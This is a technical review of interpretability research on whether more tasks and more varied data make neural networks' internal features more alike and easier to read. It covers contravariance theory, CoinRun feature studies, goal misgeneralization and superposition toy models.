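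The theory requires at least as many tasks as there are categories in total. That is 25 for five variables with five categories each, although 20 were enough in practice. With 30 tasks, only three of five networks solved every task perfectly, and those three were aligned. On a coloured version of dSprites with 50 tasks, three of five networks had units for all 29 categories, and the other two had units for 26 and 28. These networks were also trained with a penalty on the absolute values of the readout weights, and the alignment was weaker without it.

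The layer has to be fairly narrow, because groups with many spare units allow mixing. It also has to pick a single winner. Gutheil and colleagues tried softmax, the graded version of winner-take-all that transformers use, but it tended to give blurred outputs with no clear winner. They suggest that their theory may help explain how well transformers generalize, but softmax's failure makes that connection doubtful.

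### Variables that take up little of the activity

A variable can have its own direction and still be hard to notice if the network's activity barely changes along it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to answer two questions about 32 binary inputs. The easy question was what value one input had, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The trained network answered both perfectly on new data.

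Despite this equality, the easy answer explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer's activity and the hard answer only about 5%, according to a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*. Most units responded to the easy answer, and even the units that held information about the hard one usually varied more with the easy one.

A common way to inspect a layer is to plot its principal components, the directions along which its activity varies most. In this network, the first two showed two clean clusters, one for each answer to the easy question, and almost no trace of the answer to the hard one. When the experimenters kept only those two components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until they kept at least four. Training on more easy questions pushed the hard question's answer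 into still later components, so in this case adding objectives made that answer harder to see.

The gap arises partly because networks usually learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed it. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways and spread its activity across the intermediate steps. When the experimenters trained the hard feature first and also counted activity related to any pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

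The bias varies with the architecture and the training method. In ordinary image networks, most activity represented colour, the easiest feature. Residual networks, whose layers have shortcut connections, represented shape most strongly in the same task, even though they learned it most slowly. Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them.

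Comparisons between networks can mislead for the same reason. A network trained on both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard question. High agreement between a model and a brain could also reflect a few simple features that both represent strongly, which is a problem if legibility means human alignment.

A linear probe fitted with labels for the hard answer would find it, because the network's output is a weighted sum of the same layer's activity. Someone who searches without labels and starts from the strongest signals is most likely to miss it. Ignoring signal strength would not solve this, since many weak directions are only noise. Lampinen and colleagues recommend checking the features found so far against everything the system does. In the small network, pushing the activity along the easy direction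 reversed every easy answer and left the hard answers unchanged, so an investigator who knew only about the easy feature would have seen that something was missing.

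## Whether more tasks leave a network fewer ways to solve them

An explanation of one network may not apply to another trained the same way, and it may be only one of several explanations that fit the first network. Both problems would shrink if training on more tasks left networks with fewer ways to solve those tasks.

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, gave the name "contravariance principle" to the idea that fewer networks can do a harder task. They call one task harder than another if every network that solves the first also solves the second. Adding an objective can't make a task easier in this sense, because any network that meets all the objectives also meets the original ones. In their example, far more networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background than could sort real photographs into 1,000 categories, and some would tell the shapes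 apart using methods that don't help with photographs.

Cao and Yamins admit that the principle is a tautology, and they do not claim that any task has a unique solution. The principle also concerns only the number of solutions, and a smaller set of solutions can be more varied. Suppose four networks solve a task, three nearly identical and the fourth very different. If a new task rules out two of the similar ones, the remaining two differ more from each other than the original four did on average. Showing that added tasks make networks more alike therefore requires either experiments or further assumptions.

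### When matching answers force matching units

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, supplied the assumptions and proved theorems about similarity, which they divide into weak and strong alignment. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if weighted sums (plus constants) convert one network's activity into the other's. They are strongly aligned if each unit in one matches a unit in the other, except for order and scale. A network with one unit for colour and one for shape is weakly but not strongly aligned with a version rotated by 45 degrees, in which each unit mixes colour and shape.

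Their first theorem says that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, they must be strongly aligned at the earlier one, at least for the units that the task uses. This follows from the nonlinear step between the layers. With ReLU units, if c rises from −1 to 1 while s stays at 3, the colour unit outputs 0 until c passes 0 and then rises, so its output has a bend. In the rotated network, the two inputs are (c + 3)/√2 and (3 − c)/√2. Both stay positive, so both outputs are straight lines, and no weighted sum of them has a bend. If the next layer gives the colour unit any weight, the bend appears there too, and the two networks are no longer weakly aligned at that layer. Networks that are weakly aligned on both sides of the ReLU step must therefore bend in the same places, which means that their units match.

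A ReLU unit counts as used if the next layer gives it nonzero weight and its input is positive for some of the data and negative for others. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty at a layer by m, the fewest used units with which a network of the given design can reach a given loss. If the layer has d units, the theorem guarantees counterparts for at least a fraction m/d of them. For example, if a layer has 100 units and no network of that design can reach the loss with fewer than 80 used units, at least 80% of the units have counterparts. Adding tasks can raise m but never lower it, so the theorem is a precise form of the claim that more objectives make networks more alike.

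The first theorem assumes that the networks are already weakly aligned. A second assumes weak alignment only at a single late layer, which two networks with the same outputs might have. Under its other assumptions, a match at one layer forces a match at the layer before, and so on towards the input, a process that Yamins and Nayebi call zippering. The theorem requires each layer to be minimal, meaning roughly that no unit duplicates what others do. The proof fails for certain exceptional settings of the weights, but weights drawn at random would have zero probability of hitting one.

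However, training does not draw weights at random, and many networks may contain redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi leave both questions open, although they see no reason for training to favour the exceptional settings. Real networks also match only approximately. One version of the theorem allows for this, but its error bound gains another factor at every layer, and nobody has calculated these factors for a standard architecture. The theorems therefore give conditions under which networks must agree, but no estimate of how closely any particular pair will agree.

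In transformers, the unit-by-unit result holds for the attention steps and the small networks inside each block, but not for the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. The residual streams of two transformers can match up to weighted sums of their coordinates, even when the individual coordinates stand for different things.

### Models that share a world but not a task

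The contravariance principle is about networks that do the same task. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* goes further, predicting that networks with different data and different objectives will also converge, because they all model the same reality. Its multitask scaling hypothesis applies Cao and Yamins's reasoning to representations. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so more general models should have more similar representations.

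The paper tested this on 78 image models. For each picture in a collection, it found the pictures that each model represented most similarly, and it scored each pair of models by the share of these neighbours they had in common. Models that solved more tasks in a standard benchmark agreed more with one another than weaker models did. This fits the hypothesis, but the models also differed in architecture and data, and the paper grouped them by how many benchmark tasks they solved, not by how many objectives they had trained on.

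It then compared image models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was, the more similar its representations were to those of image models. The similarity was higher still for CLIP, an image model trained with captions, but it fell after CLIP was trained further on image classification alone. This drop is some evidence that narrowing the objectives moves a model away from the shared representation.

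The agreement between image and language models has turned out to be rather coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that the original test used only 1,024 pictures. In such a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, so any two models that recognise cars will agree. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for an image model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model.

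With 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours each, a standard pair of image and text models scored 0.135, when chance would give about 0.01. With 15 million pictures, the score was 0.008. Pairs of the same kind, such as two image models, kept their level of agreement as the collection grew. The score for images and text also held steady when the neighbourhood was kept at 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

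They also found that the benefit of a stronger language model levels off for recent models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the original trend continues if the captions are clean and informative, though agreement between images and text remained far below agreement within images or within text. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) is more favourable to the hypothesis, reporting that the shared structure reflects distinctions that people also make. Part of the disagreement comes from how similarity is measured. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), different similarity scores give inconsistent results, and there is no consensus on what the models are supposed to be converging to.

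Yamins and Nayebi expect much weaker agreement in this setting than between two solutions to one task. This matters to someone inspecting a model, because an explanation of how one model separates cars from animals might also hold for a model with different training, but an explanation of how it arranges the cars probably would not.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Similarity between networks doesn't show how many explanations fit a single network. Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations for their small XOR network by testing every subnetwork with all other units and connections removed. They called a subnetwork a perfect circuit if it gave the right answer for every input, and found 85 of them.

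Next they looked for ways to describe each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND (1 only if both inputs are 1) and OR (1 if at least one is). Several descriptions often fit, because a unit's activity is a number and the investigator must choose the cutoff above which it counts as 1. Suppose a unit's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when exactly one is 1, and 0.9 when both are. With a cutoff of 0.2 the unit computes OR, and with a cutoff of 0.6 it computes AND. The description of each later unit depends on the descriptions of the units that feed it, so the possibilities multiply. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

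Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction. They started from the two rival algorithms that match this network and found 159 places in it that could be carrying out one of them.

They then trained networks of the same size on between one and six gates at once. All the gates used the same two inputs, so the networks had more functions to compute but no new variables to store. The researchers expected each network to use its few units more efficiently, with a smaller part of the network serving each gate. The number of explanations fell significantly as they added gates up to four, whichever direction they searched from. Beyond four, there was no significant change. This is direct evidence that added objectives can make a network more legible in the strictest sense, although the benefit stopped early even in a setting that favoured it. The counts are averages over the gates,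 so a person would still have to choose among explanations for each gate separately.

Enlarging the network had the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues found that widening the hidden layers from two units to five, with a single gate to learn, raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of places that could hold an algorithm from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one such place, and none had only one circuit interpretation. These counts are too low, because the search left out the denser circuits. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Developers who add objectives usually enlarge the network as well, and in these experiments the two changes had opposite effects.

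### Recurrent networks with more to do

The most extensive test of the contravariance principle is by Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks, 50 for each condition, from different random starting weights. Each condition used one of four tasks:

- remembering the last signal on each of several input channels
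- comparing two pulses separated by a delay
- producing a wave of a requested frequency
- tracking a position from speed and direction

Training stopped when a network reached a fixed error for its task, so the networks being compared performed about equally well.

The researchers compared the networks at three levels. For behaviour, they tested the networks on trials or delays twice as long as those in training and measured how much the networks' errors varied. For activity, they fitted a rule to each network that predicts its next hidden state from recent ones, then measured how far apart two networks' rules were after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. For weights, they measured the distance between two networks' recurrent connections after reordering the units to make the connections match as closely as possible.

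They made the tasks more demanding in three ways. They added channels, each with its own independent signal, which gave the networks new variables to store. In the pulse task, they also tried a longer delay and, separately, an auxiliary loss that required the network to report the size of the difference between the pulses as well as which was larger. All three changes made the networks' activity more alike and their behaviour on longer trials more consistent, but made their weights less alike. The auxiliary loss also gave the networks additional line attractors, which are continuous rows of stable states that can hold a quantity such as the size of a difference.

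Huang and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much training has to change a network's weights. On an easy task, a network can rely largely on the random features it starts with, which researchers call lazy learning. Its weights change little, and its activity stays different from that of other networks because each started with different random features. A harder task forces a network to build features suited to the task. Networks that do this develop similar activity, but their weights end up further apart because each has moved a long way from a different starting point. Huang and colleagues also suggest that good solutions to harder tasks lie further apart in the space of possible weights.

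They tested the first part of this account by varying how strongly training reshapes a network's features while keeping the task the same. Stronger reshaping again made the networks' activity more alike and their weights less alike. However, their behaviour on longer trials became less consistent, possibly because the networks fitted the training conditions too closely. The table gives the direction of each effect.

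| Change | Activity | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| More demanding task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Wider network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring simpler weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The last two rows are separate effects. Widening a network usually makes its learning lazier, which would make activity less alike across networks, so the researchers held the strength of feature learning constant while varying width. Without that control, the widest networks on the channel-memory task became lazier and their activity diverged. The penalties either pushed individual weights towards zero or limited the recurrent connections to a few dominant patterns. Both remove features that the task does not need, which leaves networks less room to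 differ. Huang and Rajan (2026) recommend larger networks, such penalties or harder tasks to researchers looking for a mechanism that networks share, in a summary of the study under the same title.

Width can increase both the similarity among networks and the number of explanations for any one of them. A wide network can closely resemble other wide networks and still contain a great many subnetworks that would each perform the task. The finding about width therefore need not conflict with Méloux and colleagues' result on size, or with Cao and Yamins's suggestion that a network only just large enough for its task is the most constrained.

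The activity result calls for caution for two reasons. First, the comparison allows any rotation, so two networks can count as alike even if their individual units respond to different things. Second, it measures how activity changes over time. When Huang and colleagues compared the patterns of activity themselves, ignoring their order, harder tasks did not consistently make the patterns more alike. They argue that this is expected because recurrent networks compute by moving through a sequence of states. But a linear probe reads those patterns, so the study gives less assurance that a probe developed on one network would find the same thing in another.

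### What a shared solution is worth

Separately trained networks may agree because the training procedure favours one solution, not because the tasks allow only one. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) tested this by training a series of recurrent networks on the same task, penalising later networks for activity that could be predicted from a weighted sum of an earlier network's activity. The later networks still solved the task, but they kept information in constantly changing patterns instead of stable states and encoded the task's variables less linearly. Some did better under difficult new conditions. In these cases, ordinary training seems to favour more readable solutions that the tasks do not require, and a different training method might not favour them.

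Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation of a network needs to be unique. Several explanations may work equally well for predicting or controlling the network, and in their experiments, choosing the simplest did not narrow the options to one. Agreement among networks has a more definite benefit, because people could reuse what they learn about one model when they inspect the next.

Researchers would still have to understand the first model, and the contravariance principle doesn't make that easier. If networks trained on Johnston and Fusi's random boundaries met Yamins and Nayebi's conditions, their units would match from one network to the next, but those units could still be blends that nobody has a name for.

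Cao and Yamins defend a different kind of understanding, that of knowing why a system has the features it has. Their main example is V1, the first visual area of the cortex. A short formula describes fairly well how its neurons respond to edges. Networks trained to recognise objects predict their responses more accurately, and the demands of that task help explain why the neurons respond as they do. But Cao and Yamins concede that this fuller account is considerably harder to grasp than the formula.

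## A game-playing agent trained on more and more levels

In 2020, a group of researchers had people judge what they found inside a network, and checked whether the network became easier to understand as its training grew more varied. The experiments on added objectives described so far used numerical tests, with variables or types of explanation that the investigators chose in advance. The 2020 study used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava pits to reach a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels at random, so training can include as many different ones as the researchers want. The only reward is still for collecting the coin, so extra levels add objectives through broader data.

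### How the researchers found features

The network takes a single 64 by 64 pixel picture as input and has no memory. Five convolutional layers, which apply the same filters across the whole picture, are followed by three ordinary layers and two outputs. One output, the policy, gives a probability for each of nine actions. The other, the value function, estimates the chance of completing the level, discounted slightly for each time step it will take. After about two billion time steps of training, the agent failed one level in 200.

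To find out what the value function depends on, the researchers used attribution, which divides an output among the parts of the network that contributed to it. Let a be the activity of a hidden layer and F(a) the value that the rest of the network computes from it. Their method, integrated gradients, raises the activity in a straight line from zero to a and adds up the effect of each component on the way:

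attribution of component i = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂aᵢ)(αa) dα

The attributions add up to F(a) − F(0). Suppose F = 0.9 − 0.4bm, where b is 1 if a buzzsaw is ahead and m is 1 if the agent is moving towards it. When both are 1, the value is 0.4 lower than when both are 0, and each component gets an attribution of −0.2.

A layer with 32 channels produces far too many attributions to read one by one. The researchers collected them from a few thousand game pictures in a table, with a row for each position in each picture and a column for each channel. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table by adding up a few recurring patterns of channels, never subtracting any. The method can't handle negative numbers, so they listed positive and negative attributions separately. The factorisation gave them eight candidate features, most of them close to a single channel.

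Finally, they labeled each feature, for example as "coin", "buzzsaw" or "enemy moving left", by looking at the parts of game pictures that activated it most. This is legibility in the second sense, whether people can tell what a part of the network responds to. The labels were not always complete. The coin feature also responded to a white square in the top left corner of the screen, which shows that the agent is running right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the picture, so the two signals did not interfere with each other.

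### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

If a feature really is how the network detects buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent run into buzzsaws and change little else. The researchers tested this by editing the weights. If v is the feature's direction in the layer's activity, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes the part of any activity that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. They built P into the weights of the next layer, so that it no longer received the feature. The table shows how often each version of the agent failed because of each hazard, over 10,000 levels.

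| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Both edits had the predicted effect. The rise in the bottom right cell is not surprising, because enemies can turn round. The edits give stronger evidence than a linear probe would, because they show that the network uses the features. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed because of them in 32.20% of levels, far more often than the edited agent. The network must therefore have had ways to detect buzzsaws that the eight features did not include.

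### The diversity hypothesis

All of this worked only in the third of the five convolutional layers. The researchers had a much harder time finding interpretable features in the others. They noticed that the third layer locates objects, and that CoinRun randomises where those objects are. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed mostly to have memorised arrangements of colour that identify them. The game also follows a few fixed rules, and the later layers seemed to mix combinations of objects in ways that were hard to decipher.

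This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, that a network will usually develop interpretable features for one kind of thing, such as objects, if its training data varies enough in that respect, and usually won't otherwise. Without diversity, a network can succeed by memorizing, so it doesn't need general features, and they expect only general features to make sense to people. Diversity can't guarantee interpretable features, because a network won't develop features for anything that doesn't matter for its task. But they expect diversity to be enough in most cases, because the lack of it is usually what stops a network from generalizing.

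To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained new agents on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with two agents for each number of levels. Two of the researchers separately rated eight features of each agent without knowing how many levels it had trained on. The next table shows averages over both agents and, for the ratings, over both raters.

| Training levels | Success on unseen levels | Features judged interpretable |
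|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its own training levels, so training performance would not have revealed the difference. One agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many time steps were left, and its features picked out irrelevant background objects.

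The ratings were noisy. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one rater judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Without the higher rating, the average for 100 levels would be about 9%, so the apparent dip at 300 levels means little. The rise between 1,000 and 30,000 levels is more reliable because it appears for both raters and both sets of agents.

The researchers called the hypothesis "highly unproven" and pointed out two flaws in the experiment. The raters could sometimes guess the number of levels from how smoothly the value function rose, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The scoring also built in part of the link between interpretability and success on new levels. A feature scored well if it consistently picked out the same objects and its effect on the value function made sense, which ruled out background objects. An agent that relied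 on the background in a perfectly readable way would therefore have scored lower.

An attempt to make the game's images more varied also failed. Feature visualisation starts from random noise and adjusts a picture until it strongly activates a chosen unit. It works well on networks trained on photographs, but beyond the first layer of the CoinRun network it produced only clouds of colour. The researchers retrained the network with randomly generated graphics for the game's objects, and also tried adding noise to the images, but still got clouds. They think the agent could still rely on small arrangements of pixels to play. If so, variety helps only when it prevents the network from using such shortcuts.

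### What a network stores when it has seen too little

A toy model suggests why features learned from narrow data are hard to read. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained a network to compress 10,000 input features into two hidden units and then reconstruct them. Each feature appeared in about one in a thousand examples.

When trained on few examples, the network stored the individual examples. They sat at the corners of a regular polygon, while the directions of the features were scattered without a pattern. With many examples, the network represented five of the features as a neat pentagon and largely ignored the rest. With an intermediate number, neither the features nor the examples formed a clear pattern. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the result, found that the network switched to general features once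 each feature had appeared about ten times in the data.

No matter how good their tools are, researchers won't find general properties in a network that has stored examples. Henighan and colleagues present this as a preliminary account and leave open whether it applies to real models.

### A coin that never moved

CoinRun's levels vary in layout, but the coin is always at the end, near a wall. The researchers thought such correlations might explain why some attributions had the wrong sign. If the value should rise by 2% when the end of a level comes into view, the network can produce the same output by adding 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or by adding 3% for the coin and subtracting 1% for the wall.

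Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels of a slightly different version of the game and then moved the coin. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The value function also rose near the end whether or not a coin was in view. These agents had trained on as many levels as the most legible agents in the earlier study, but the coin had always been at the end of the level. Their network was different, so this does not prove that the earlier team's coin feature was mislabelled, but it does show that a feature with a sensible label can mislead an observer about what the agent is pursuing.

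In a further test, the agent was able to walk through the final wall. The value function was highest just before the wall, but in all 114 trials where the agent reached the wall, it walked through it. The value function and the policy had learned to track different things. The earlier study chose its features by their effect on the value function, so those features may not explain how the agent acts.

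When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make an agent collect them anywhere. Neither paper tested whether the agents' features also became easier for humans to interpret.

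### More data or more variety

The CoinRun experiment could not separate the number of levels from their variety, because every new level added to both. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated quantity from variety in image classifiers trained to report two properties of an object, such as its shape and colour. With up to four times as many training pictures of the same combinations, accuracy on new combinations stayed 60 to 80 percentage points lower than on familiar ones. Accuracy on new combinations rose when the training pictures covered more of the possible combinations.

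The representations changed in stages. When training covered less than about 10% of the combinations, even a linear probe fitted on examples of every combination often misclassified the properties. From about 25%, the probe was almost perfectly accurate. The network's activity came close to a sum of one vector for the shape and one for the colour only above about 75%, with the two sets of vectors nearly at right angles. The accuracy of a probe fitted with full labels would therefore not distinguish the second stage from the third.

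Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, ran a similar test on transformers that had to continue patterns. For example, the right answer after "cat dog dog, sun moon" is "moon", because the third word repeats the second, and after "cat dog cat, sun moon" it is "sun". The experiment used arbitrary tokens instead of words. Li and Webb tested whether a network represented the third word's role separately from the word itself by subtracting the average activity for one role, adding the average for the other, and counting how often the answer switched to match the other pattern.

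With 200 training examples, the swap almost never worked, and with 100,000 it always did. But the networks trained on 200 examples also couldn't solve new ones, so it is more informative to compare networks that could. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two patterns to learn, the networks solved new examples well, but the swap worked only 5% of the time. With ten patterns, it worked 95% of the time. The ten patterns were also longer, so length may have contributed to the difference. Much longer training on the small vocabulary also made the swap work, which suggests that variety partly speeds up a change that would happen anyway.

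A network without the transformer's attention mechanism also passed the test every time, but Li and Webb say it is still an open question how that network implements the roles. People can therefore control a variable inside a network without being able to explain how the network computes it.

### The same fact in different sentences

The closest parallel to ordinary language-model training is *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025), which trained small transformers to predict the next token in artificial text made from 100 facts and ten templates. Each fact was a fixed pair of tokens, like a country and its capital, and each template was a rule for generating filler tokens around the pair. Templates could differ in their filler, the position of the pair, or both.

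The researchers varied the share of templates in which each fact appeared, from 10% to 90%. Individual facts and templates were about equally frequent at every setting, so only the variety of their combinations changed. All the networks eventually recalled every fact in its familiar templates. In unfamiliar templates, networks trained with very low diversity recalled facts badly if the position of the pair varied between templates. If the position was fixed, low diversity only slowed them a little. After about 3,000 training steps, networks trained with intermediate diversity did best, and those trained with high diversity overtook them later.

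Behnia and colleagues tested whether the fault lay in the hidden features or in how the network used them. They froze everything except the final layer, which turns hidden activity into predictions, and retrained that layer from scratch. Even retraining it on diverse data barely helped when the features had been learned with low diversity. But with features learned with high diversity, a final layer trained on the narrow data worked perfectly in new templates. Performance fell again when they let those features keep training on the narrow data.

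The researchers also measured whether the hidden activity clustered by fact or by template. As diversity rose, the template clusters faded, while the fact clusters stayed about as distinct. In a separate test, they individually switched off the transformer's attention heads, which move information between positions. Every head mattered a little to every fact when diversity was low, but certain heads mattered much more for particular facts when it was high. This might help someone locate where a network handles a fact.

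This is some way short of legibility to people. The researchers measured the clusters using labels for every fact and template, and didn't ask anyone to work out what a cluster stood for without the labels. An observer also couldn't have spotted a problem from how distinct the clusters were, because the clusters by fact were already clear at low diversity, in the same kind of text where the networks failed badly to recall facts in new templates. None of these later studies had people judge the features, which was the central step of the CoinRun experiment. Zimmermann and colleagues did so for image models, including some trained on hundreds of millions of pictures.

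## What happens when a network must store more features than it has dimensions

Varied training data usually gives a network more features to represent. A network trained on the video game CoinRun has only a few kinds of object to represent, but a language model trained on web text has to represent millions of people, places and ideas, using layers with only thousands of units. When the features outnumber the dimensions, the network must either leave some out or store them in superposition, as overlapping directions.

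### A small network that has to choose

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this choice in a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is either 0 or, with some probability, a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m hidden units, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

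h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction in the hidden space. To rebuild a feature, the network measures how far h extends along that feature's direction, adds a constant from b, and replaces any negative result with zero. Training minimises the average of

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature i costs.

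Without the ReLU step, storing more features than dimensions never lowers the loss. When two features' directions overlap, each active feature produces a false reading of the other, called interference, which raises the loss by more than storing the extra feature lowers it. The ReLU removes some of this interference. If two features point in opposite directions, either one alone gives a negative reading for the other, which the ReLU turns into zero. A slightly negative bias b also removes small positive readings. Most of the remaining errors come from inputs with several active features, and such inputs are uncommon when each feature is rarely active.

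For a network with two hidden units and five features of decreasing importance, the result depended on sparsity, the share of inputs in which a feature is zero.

| Sparsity | What the network stores |
|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% | The four most important features, as two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90% | All five features, as the corners of a pentagon |

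In a network with 20 features and five hidden units, overlap began among the less important features and spread to the more important ones as sparsity rose.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has one hidden unit and two equally important features, such as how much a text is about chess (x₁) and how much it is about volcanoes (x₂). Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and when active its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

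The network could dedicate its unit to chess and always guess the average for volcanoes. The average of x₂ is p/2 and the average of its square is p/3, so the expected squared error is

p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4

Alternatively, it could store the two in opposite directions, as h = x₁ − x₂, with b set to zero. It then rebuilds x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h). This is exact when at most one feature is active. If both are active, with values of 0.7 and 0.2, then h is 0.5 and the network outputs 0.5 and 0. Both outputs are wrong by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two such random numbers averages 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so the expected cost is

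p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3

Overlap gives a lower loss than the dedicated unit whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is about 0.003 with overlap and 0.031 with the dedicated unit. At p = 1, when both features are always active, the loss is 0.333 with overlap and 0.083 with the dedicated unit. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size and found that they switched abruptly between arrangements like these as the features' sparsity and importance changed.

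Overlap makes the network harder to read in two ways. The unit is polysemantic, since it rises with chess and falls with volcanoes. Even the best linear probe explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. Shi and colleagues derive this limit for features that are either on or off, and it also applies here. At p = 0.1, the network's own ReLU readout explains about 95% of the variance, so the probe would greatly understate what the network holds.

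### A budget of dimensions

To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues used

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is the direction Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The top measures how strongly the network stores the feature, and the bottom adds up how much every feature, including this one, lies along the same direction. A feature with its own perpendicular direction scores 1. A member of an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and a corner of a pentagon scores 2/5. The scores cannot add up to more than the number of hidden dimensions, so once the layer is full, one feature can gain room only if others lose it.

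*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) calls the same quantity capacity and analyzes how training should divide it. In its simplified model, the most important features each get a whole dimension and the least important get none. Features in between can share dimensions, but only if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a variable's spread comes from rare, extreme values, and is 3 for a bell curve. A feature that is active with probability p, and uniform between −1 and 1 when active, has a kurtosis of 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. This threshold is close to the 4/7 of the worked case, although the two models differ. Both predict that networks will share dimensions among rare features but not among common ones.

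### What an added objective does to the load

Adding objectives that depend on the same few variables doesn't increase the number of features a network must store. When an objective needs new features and the network's width stays the same, the network has to overlap features or drop some.

Added tasks can also change the layout without bringing any new features. Suppose several new tasks all depend on chess, so that an error about volcanoes now counts only r times as much as an error about chess. Repeating the calculation above shows that overlap is better only if p is below 4r/(2 + 5r). With p = 0.3, the network should overlap the two features when they are equally important. If chess becomes ten times as important, the limit falls to 0.16, and the network does better to use the whole unit for chess and stop representing volcanoes. The unit is then easier to label, but only because it no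 longer carries information about volcanoes.

Broader data also tends to make each feature rarer. In chess commentary, almost every sentence contains chess terms. If other material makes up nine tenths of a broader training set, those terms become about ten times less frequent, so overlap between their features and others causes less interference. Features from unrelated subjects seldom occur together, so they can share directions with little interference. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of marine biology and abstract algebra.

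One feature's direction can depend on how often another is active. Elhage and colleagues started with five equally common features whose directions formed a pentagon, then varied how often one was active. When it became more common, the other directions moved away from it. When it became rare enough, the network dropped it and rearranged the other four into two opposite pairs. If this happens in large models, new training data on one subject could change how a network represents another.

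These are extrapolations, because Elhage and colleagues varied the features directly instead of adding tasks. Developers also tend to enlarge a model when they broaden its training, so the number of features per dimension could rise or fall.

### Reading and computing with overlapping features

A network can recover overlapping features only while few of them are active at once. Suppose three features have directions that point from the center of an equilateral triangle to its corners. If all three are equally active, the directions cancel and the hidden activity is zero, just as it is when none are active, so no readout can distinguish the two cases.

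In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) proved how many features can be active at once without such failures, using the same formula, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), with features that are on or off. If the directions are spread evenly enough, the network can almost always identify a random set of active features whose size is at most on the order of m/log n. Their result guarantees success for every possible set only up to about √m active features. Ignoring constants, a layer with m = 10,000 units and n = 1,000,000 features could handle about 700 random features at once, or 100 in the worst case.

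The width a network needs also depends on how its features are read out. Shi and colleagues report that reading each feature with a single weighted sum requires a width that grows nearly with the square of the number of active features. Searching for the smallest set of features that explains the activity requires a width roughly proportional to that number.

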